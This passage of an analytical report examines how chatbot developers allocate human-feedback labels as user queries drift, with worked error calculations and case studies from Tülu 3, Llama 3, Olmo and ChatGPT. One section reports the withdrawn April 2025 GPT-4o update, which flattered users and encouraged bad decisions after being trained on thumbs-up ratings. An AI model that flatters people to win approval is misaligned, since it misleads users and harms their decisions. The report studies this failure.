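The same training sets contain far more maths and code than ChatGPT's users ask for. Maths makes up about 36% of Tülu 3's prompts. Maths and code together make up about two thirds of the training examples for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, though some of those examples repeat a prompt with a different answer. All technical help, including maths and data analysis, made up about 5% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. That figure may leave out maths homework counted as tutoring, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

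Ai2's Tülu 3 team set these shares by starting with a list of core skills, including knowledge recall, mathematics, coding and safety, and looking for areas where openly documented training methods lagged behind. It did not base the shares on a usage log. To see how good the model could get at maths, the team trained versions that specialised in it, then mixed in other data to bring the general model closer to that level.

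People seldom ask a model to do what it can't do, so a log from a chatbot without web search will contain few usable examples of how to choose a search query, read the results and search again. Meta still trained Llama 3 to use a search engine. For maths, Meta ran short of usable prompts as the questions got harder, so it listed mathematical skills, identified those where the model did badly, and asked people to write questions for them. This was fully targeted labelling, but Meta chose the targets by measuring the model's weaknesses rather than by looking at user traffic.

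An ability that a developer plans to add may need very few training examples, as Llama 3's handling of long documents shows. When Meta trained the model only on short texts, it got much worse at handling long ones. Human labelling was impractical because long texts take so long to read, so earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote most of the examples. Meta found the best balance between long and short tasks when these examples made up 0.1% of the training mix. A developer that divided its labels strictly by past traffic might have included no long examples at all.

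Labelling plans still depend partly on demand. *Tulu 3* mentions common uses as well as the team's own needs, and Meta cites developers' wide use of language models for code. Traffic can therefore influence planned labelling too, but more slowly and with more human judgement, since staff have to notice a use and decide to plan for it.

Training a model to improve selected skills can also make it worse at ordinary conversation. Ai2 continued the last stage of training for its larger Think model and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions. Its score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, fell from 74.2 to 69.1, about four times the typical variation between repeated runs of such a test.

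### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

User ratings avoid most of the labelling lag because the person who asks the question also supplies the label. OpenAI used more of these ratings in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new score, together with other changes, had weakened the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test of each change on its own.

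The ratings probably matched the current query mix better than any labelling project could have, but they failed because they measured whether people liked an answer at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Wei and colleagues' model of retraining on users' picks predicts this kind of problem, although one update is far too little evidence to confirm the model.

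Out-of-date tests made the failure harder to catch. OpenAI conceded that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a main focus. None of its pre-release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. This is the clearest case in these documents of drift doing harm, since the mix of queries had changed but the tests still reflected OpenAI's earlier concerns.

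OpenAI's account does not show that the model caused the growth in requests for personal advice. OpenAI had released five major updates since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, and these may have made people more willing to confide in the model. But people may also have grown used to chatbots in general. The April update can't explain the growth, because the growth came first.

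The withdrawal provides only a weak natural experiment. The release was complete on Friday 25 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and it began restoring the old model on Monday. An analyst with the logs could check whether personal questions rose and then fell on those dates, but would need other weekends as a baseline because personal use tends to rise on weekends anyway. Three days is also very little time for people's habits to change.

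OpenAI's trials before release are more promising. OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and records ratings, preferences and usage patterns. If those records include topics, the company may already know whether some of its updates changed what people asked. But it couldn't tell from a difference alone whether labels or other changes in the update were responsible.

### Clinicians and very rare conversations

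In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it was improving ChatGPT's answers to people in mental distress because it had seen users turn to ChatGPT in their most difficult moments. More than 170 clinicians helped, and OpenAI released the improved model in October.

OpenAI published these estimates of how rare the conversations were and how much the answers improved:

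| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Fall in undesired answers, compared with August's GPT-5 (live traffic) | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

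Consumers sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.01% is about 260,000 messages a day. Messages that suggest psychosis or mania are hard to find at that rate, because a grader reading at random would have to go through about 10 million messages to collect 1,000 of them.

An automatic detector helps, but most of the messages it flags may be irrelevant. Suppose a million messages include 100 relevant ones, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 90 relevant messages and about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are relevant. Clinicians reviewing them would waste most of their time unless someone sorted the messages again first.

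OpenAI claims large improvements, but they come from different comparisons. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, while the figures for live traffic compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose the automated test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers. If it chose them partly by seeing where the older model failed, any different model would show some of the improvement, because it would fail on different cases. Clinicians also disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases about whether an answer was acceptable.

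OpenAI reported the quality of its answers in later traffic, but gave only one estimate of each share of queries, with no earlier or later figure for comparison. People outside the company cannot tell from these figures whether users in distress came back more often after the update, stopped coming, or behaved as before.

A second estimate would have been hard to trust. In the detector example, a rise in false alarms from 0.1% to 0.12% of other messages would add about 200 flagged messages per million, twice the number of truly relevant ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users' behaviour changed.

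The number of conversations about emotional reliance or suicide can't be used to measure the quality of the model's answers. OpenAI trained the model to encourage people who depended on it emotionally to seek out other people. If that worked, such conversations should become rarer, but they would also become rarer if people disliked the new answers and switched to another chatbot. Better answers about suicide might instead lead more people to ask for help. In health or tax, a developer can hope that good answers bring more questions, but here the labels were partly meant to reduce demand.

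The labels' own effect would also be hard to isolate, because in the same period OpenAI added crisis hotlines and break reminders, and sent some sensitive conversations to different models. In a later post on recognising risk that builds up over time, OpenAI reported that adding safety summaries made no meaningful difference to which answers users preferred in everyday chats. This is a useful check for side effects, but it too concerns answers rather than users' queries.

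### Evidence for the whole loop

None of these developers reports changing how it divided its labels and then measuring who used its model and what they asked. InstructGPT comes closest, because its users' prompts were labelled to train later versions. But OpenAI had no comparison group of customers using a model trained on different labels, so it is unknown which questions the first labels attracted.

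Meta's documents on Llama can't show whether targeted labelling changes what users ask next, because Meta's labellers wrote the prompts. Ai2's reuse of WildChat can't show this either. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so a better Olmo model would not change the next WildChat prompt. In effect, Ai2 trained on the kind of fixed outside data that, in the theory of retraining, makes runaway feedback less likely, but that data came from another product's users.

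The companies with the most traffic have often said little about how they choose prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found that in Anthropic's 2022 work, paid workers wrote to the model about any topic they liked. It found no further information on prompt selection in Anthropic's later work, and no figures for the amount of human feedback.

Anthropic's work on relationship advice and OpenAI's work on health connect recent traffic to training more directly, but neither company describes a comparison group that used a model trained without the new data.

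## What an out-of-date query mix costs, and how labels can be divided

If a developer had divided its labels according to ChatGPT's July 2024 query mix and deployed the resulting model a year later, the model's average error would have been about 5% higher than with an up-to-date mix, under simple assumptions. Its error on multimedia requests, the topic that had grown fastest, would have been about 50% higher. These figures are calculated, because no developer has published measurements of the real effect. Both numbers change a good deal under other assumptions, but most of the harm to growing uses usually doesn't show in the average.

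### A year-old mix, worked through

The calculation uses the six topic shares from ChatGPT's usage records. These shares changed by a total variation distance of 0.19 over the year. The calculation assumes that all topics are equally hard, that labels for one topic don't help with another, and that a topic's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves the error.

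Let *q* be a topic's share of the traffic and *a* its share of *N* labels. Up to a constant,

average error = sum over topics of *q* / √(*aN*)

One more label for a topic lowers this average by an amount proportional to *q* / *a*^(3/2). If that amount is larger for tax than for cooking, the developer gains by moving a label from cooking to tax. At the best division no such move helps, so the amounts are equal for all topics, and

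*a* is proportional to *q*^(2/3)

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives a general rule for dividing labels among topics. If error falls as the number of labels to the power −*p*, the best label share for each topic is proportional to (traffic share × difficulty)^(1/(*p* + 1)). When topics are equally difficult and *p* = 1/2, the exponent is 2/3, so a topic with eight times the traffic of another should get only four times as many labels.

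| Topic | Traffic, July 2024 | Traffic, a year later | Best label share, old mix | Best label share, new mix | Change in error from using the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 29.8% | 22.1% | −14% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 25.8% | 25.1% | −1% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 15.9% | 22.1% | +18% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 14.3% | 7.8% | −26% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 4.3% | 9.7% | +50% |
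| Everything else | 7% | 11% | 10.0% | 13.2% | +15% |
| **Average, weighted by new traffic** | | | | | **+5.4%** |

The average error rises so little because the old division also gives some topics more labels than they need. The three topics that grew add 10.8% to the average error, and the other three reduce it by 5.4%. People who ask for writing or code get slightly better answers than they would under the best division, while people with newer uses get much worse ones. Multimedia is only 7% of the traffic, so a 50% rise in its error adds less than 5% to the average.

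A developer could restore the average by labelling 11% more examples in the old proportions. That would not fix multimedia, which would need more than twice its old number of labels.

### Changing the assumptions

Labels for one topic often help with others, as InstructGPT's handling of code suggested. Rolf and colleagues allow for this by splitting a group's error into a part that depends on the number of examples from that group, a part that depends on the total number of examples, and a part that no amount of data removes. How the developer divides the labels affects only the first part. If half the average error under the best division came from a part common to all topics, the extra error from the old mix would fall to 2.7% on average and 29% for multimedia.

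The square-root rule may also overstate how much labels reduce error. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and book reviews, and found exponents from about 0.02 to 0.54. Only the exponents for the two groups of photographs were close to 1/2. With an exponent of 0.1, the old mix would raise average error by 1.2% and multimedia error by 12%. But labels would then reduce error so slowly that making up the difference would take 13% more of them, slightly more than under the square-root rule. None of these datasets involved chatbots, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact exponents, since a range of values can fit the same data.

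An out-of-date query mix can increase error more when categories are finer. Suppose multimedia's growth came entirely from image-making, which rose from 1% to 6% of traffic while other media stayed at 1%. The total variation distance is still 0.19, but the increase in average error grows to 7%, and error on image-making is 79% higher than it would be with an up-to-date mix. A developer who labels by broad topic would miss this because its records would have only one multimedia category.

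The formula breaks down for a task that nobody had asked for when the developer sampled the queries. It assigns the task no labels, so the square-root rule gives an infinite error. A real model's error would be finite, though perhaps large. If a new task makes up 2% of traffic and the model's error on it is five times the previous average, the overall average rises by 8%. This is more than the rise caused by all the drift between known topics in the main calculation.

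Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, show more generally that even an unlimited supply of old data can be no more useful than a limited amount of current data, partly because old samples lack new words and products. They trained a version of GPT-2 on Reddit posts from different periods and measured how well it predicted the next word in current text. After about seven years, 100 MB of posts was as useful as 50 MB of new ones. This decay is slow, but predicting the next word relies heavily on grammar and common phrases, which change less than what people ask a chatbot to do. They also prove that the proportional loss from using old data grows with the size of the dataset, so a single rate of decay would not suit both a start-up and OpenAI.

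### Weighting errors by harm

Weighting errors by traffic share gives the model's overall error rate, which treats all mistakes as equally harmful. To account for differences in harm, the developer multiplies each topic's traffic share by the harm of a typical error in that topic, then raises the product to the power of 2/3.

The effect is largest for rare, dangerous conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The table shows how many of 10,000 labels those messages would get under different rules, assuming all other messages follow the later ChatGPT mix. The harm weights are invented.

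| Rule | Labels for messages about suicide |
|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 5 |
| Traffic to the power 2/3 | 36 |
| The same, if an error does 100 times the usual harm | about 720 |
| The same, if an error does 1,000 times the usual harm | about 2,650 |

These numbers depend far more on the harm weight the developer gives an error than on last year's drift. If such messages doubled to 0.1% of traffic, the number of labels they get at a harm weight of 100 would rise only from about 720 to about 1,100.

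OpenAI's testing gave these conversations far more weight than their share of traffic would. Clinicians compared models on more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations, including 630 about self-harm and suicide. A random sample of 1,800 messages would contain, on average, fewer than one such message. The company also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for future models, so graders will keep checking it even if its share of traffic falls.

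A developer might instead try to minimise the error of whichever topic does worst. With equally difficult topics, that means giving each the same number of labels. In the ChatGPT example, an even split would raise average error by 6.2%, and drift between the six topics would not change that average. But the split depends heavily on the list of categories. Dividing writing into five categories would make ten in total and raise writing's share of the labels from a sixth to a half.

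### Rules for dividing the budget

The next table compares several divisions with the best one for the later ChatGPT mix, under the original assumptions.

| How labels are divided | Average error | Multimedia error |
|---|---|---|
| New mix, in proportion to traffic | +1.4% | +18% |
| Old mix, traffic to the power 2/3 | +5.4% | +50% |
| Old mix, in proportion to traffic | +14% | +121% |
| Old mix, power 2/3, at least 10% for each topic | +3.0% | −1% |
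| Evenly between the six topics | +6.2% | −24% |

**Following the latest mix.** If ChatGPT's mix had moved steadily through the year, the penalty for using a six-month-old mix would have been only 1.2% on average and 16% for multimedia. Halving the labelling lag therefore removes more than three quarters of the average penalty, though it may mean paying for smaller batches and more frequent training. Proportional labelling works well only with current data, so the 2/3 rule is safer for a developer who can't avoid a long lag. The 2/3 rule also weakens the feedback loop, because a topic whose traffic doubles gets at most 59% more labels.

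Seegmiller and Preum found a small penalty for older data, which is the best published evidence for matching labelling to the current query mix. Part of that penalty may come from better answers in the newer data. A team that finds its queries through failure reports also needs some random sampling to avoid the runaway feedback loop in the policing model.

A developer could estimate what the query mix will be when the model is released instead of using the latest mix, but such projections can be unreliable. In OpenAI's Signals data, writing fell from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 25.7% in June 2025. A straight line through those two figures predicts about 14% for September 2026, but the true share was 21.4%, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. For information seeking, the same method predicts 20.5%, close to the true share of 20.2%.

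Straight-line projections can also give impossible results. Extending the shares in the main calculation by another year leaves technical help with −2% of the traffic. Projecting only part of the recent change would guard against this, but a developer would need several years of its own records to learn how much to project. Forecasting is better suited to regular events such as tax deadlines.

**Guaranteeing each topic a minimum.** In the table, a 10% minimum removes multimedia's shortfall and cuts the average increase in error from 5.4% to 3.0%. If the mix had not changed, the same minimum would have raised average error by 1.5%, which seems acceptable for protection against an unexpected launch. The number of topics limits how high the minimum can be.

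Rolf and colleagues found support for this in experiments that held the size of the training set fixed and varied how much of it came from each of two groups. With photographs of animals and vehicles, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the examples. With skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Between those extremes, average error changed little, while the error for each group could change considerably. A developer can therefore often reduce errors for a small group with little harm to everyone else.

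They also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide a larger collection. Using 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, they estimated how fast error fell in each genre as reviews were added, then chose a split to reduce the larger of the two errors. On average, this gave lower error in the worse-served genre than an even split or a split by population, without raising overall error. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of 40,000 new reviews for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, so a developer using this method should also set a minimum share for each genre.

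**Reserving labels for rare or unfamiliar queries.** A minimum protects only topics already on the list. To prepare for others, a developer could set aside 5% of its labels for queries that fit no category or that the model flags as unusual. If these labels help with nothing else, error on the known topics rises by 2.6%. In the earlier example, where a new task makes up 2% of traffic, the reserve would reduce the rise in average error from 8% to about 4.4%, provided all of it went to that task. The reserve would lower average error overall only if the new task reached about 0.8% of traffic.

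Finding the right queries is harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because many unusual prompts are nonsense or abuse. Worst-group training has the same problem. OpenAI's work on mental distress shows that a company can find and label very rare conversations when it knows what to look for. There is much less published evidence on whether a general reserve of labels catches new uses before they become common.

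**Writing prompts for abilities not yet released.** Nobody could have sampled requests for GPT-4o's image generator before people had access to it. Developers have to invent prompts for a new ability or collect them from testers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and Meta did for Llama's tools. This can prepare a model for launch day, but invented prompts may not resemble real ones, and labels are wasted if the ability is delayed or few people use it. A sensible compromise is to write a small set before launch and save most of the budget for the first weeks of real traffic, bearing in mind that a launch spike overstates lasting demand.

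### Choosing individual examples

The rules above set how many labels each topic gets. Active selection chooses the examples a model seems likely to learn most from. Recent studies differ on how much this helps.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. The model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt. Active selection picked the prompts where the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers whose implied scores differed most, while random selection picked pairs at random. With the same number of labels, active selection gave little or no consistent advantage and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection.

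*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Thirty open models answered each prompt, and a reward model estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The best methods chose two answers with a large predicted gap in quality. The resulting data matched or beat data from fixed selection methods with as little as one sixth of the labels.

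Differences in the pool of answers may explain much of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues could choose between good and bad answers from many models. Oh and colleagues had only varied answers from one model, so a random pair may have been nearly as useful as a chosen one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that many earlier methods also used selection criteria that don't suit preference data. Zhao and Jun prove a bound on the number of labels their own method needs and report that it uses labels more efficiently than existing methods.

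This work bears only indirectly on drift. Melikidze and colleagues choose answers within each prompt, so their method leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. Oh and colleagues do choose prompts, but from fixed collections, and they did not test on later traffic. In both studies, automated judges supplied the preferences. A developer paying physicians would save more from a sixfold reduction in labels, but would first need to know whether physicians' preferences would produce the same reduction.

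### Reweighting old labels

A developer can keep old labels and change how much each one counts. In 2000, Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by its kind's share of the new data divided by its share of the old. With the ChatGPT shares, a writing label gets a weight of 24/36, or 0.67, and a multimedia label gets 7/2, or 3.5.

This has a price. If the developer collected 10,000 labels in proportion to the old traffic, only 200 concern multimedia, and after weighting they count as 700. Any peculiarity in those 200 examples therefore has 3.5 times its former influence. The usual formula for the equivalent number of unweighted labels is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

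10,000² / 13,001 ≈ 7,700

So 10,000 old labels are about as useful as 7,700 fresh ones. Had the developer followed the 2/3 rule from the start, they would be about as useful as 8,800 fresh ones, because the smaller topics would have had more labels.

The calculation applies most directly to test labels. Suppose graders score 10,000 old questions and the developer wants the model's average score on today's mix. Reweighting corrects the average, but leaves it as uncertain as an average from 7,700 fresh questions. That may be adequate, and it requires no new labels. However, reweighting assumes that the questions within each topic have stayed the same, which is unlikely if multimedia requests have changed from analysing photographs to drawing cartoons.

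In training, reweighting helps only when the model is too simple to fit every topic, so that fitting one better means fitting another worse. The weights then shift this trade-off towards today's traffic. If the model can fit every topic and has enough data, the old mix does no lasting harm, as in Hardt's analysis. The main calculation has no such trade-off between topics. Multimedia error is higher there because the topic has 433 labels instead of 973, and counting each label several times would not reduce it.

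Experiments with neural networks are discouraging too. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weights made a clear difference early in training, which faded as training continued. After enough passes through the data, even weights as extreme as 256 to 1 mostly gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments on small datasets and reached broadly the same conclusion. Both sets of experiments involved classification, and developers often fine-tune chatbots for only a few passes, so weights might matter more for chatbots.

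Rolf and colleagues compared reweighting with collecting a better mix of data. Reweighting helped most when one group had very few examples, but it helped less than collecting a better mix did. Reweighting made almost no difference on two of their datasets and increased the error on book reviews.

No weight can make up for a kind of query that the old sample doesn't contain. If a new task makes up 3% of today's traffic and none of last year's, its weight would be 3 divided by 0. The developer has to collect new examples of that task.

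### Separating the causes of drift

To choose among these rules, a developer needs to know whether its own releases are changing the mix. The most direct way to find out is a random holdback, which keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old model after everyone else gets the new one. Both groups are exposed to the same news, school terms and publicity.

Suppose tax questions make up 2.0% of queries in both groups before a release. Three months later, they make up 2.6% in the holdback group and 2.9% in the other. The 0.6-point rise in the holdback group is outside drift, which includes any uses people slowly discovered in the old model. The 0.3-point difference between the groups is model-induced drift, a third of the other group's 0.9-point rise. If the developer counts one query per user, a holdback group of about 40,000 people would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference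 between 2.0% and 2.2%, as long as the other group is much larger.

People in the holdback group may leave if they dislike the old model, and comparing only those who remain would mix changes in habits with changes in who stays. The developer should therefore report total queries per person originally assigned, with zeros for those who left, alongside the shares. The developer also shouldn't withhold urgent safety improvements to take a measurement, so the method suits routine updates better than changes to answers about suicide.

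A holdback among existing users can't show who signs up because of a better model. Randomly assigning new users to a model when they join would show how it affects their habits, but not their decision to join, which they have already made. Releasing the model first in randomly chosen cities or countries could also capture its effect on sign-ups. However, people elsewhere might hear about it and join early or wait for the release, making the difference between places harder to interpret. The closest published design is the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, which held the task fixed.

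A holdback measures changes in the questions. To measure changes in the answers, the developer can save random samples of queries from different months and run several models on all of them. With invented rates of bad answers, the results might look like this:

| | March queries | June queries |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 8% |
| New model | 5% | 4% |

Live monitoring would show a fall from 10% to 4%. But the old model also does better on the June queries, so they must be easier. On the same questions, the new model halves the rate. OpenAI could use this method to check how much of the 71% fall in flagged health answers came from its model.

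The developer can use the same samples to detect when labels are going out of date. After each release, the developer would keep a frozen copy of the model and grade it every month on new queries. A rising error rate might only mean that queries have become harder for any model, so the developer also needs a comparison model trained on newer labels, as in the study by Seegmiller and Preum. One of their pairings tested a model trained on periods 0 to 3 against a model trained on data up to period 7, using data from period 7. The model trained on the older data lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

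A random sample of 1,000 queries from the later ChatGPT mix would contain only about 70 multimedia requests, too few to detect anything but a large change in their error rate. Graders can instead label a few hundred queries from each topic, report each topic's error rate separately, and weight those rates by each topic's share of current traffic to get the overall average.
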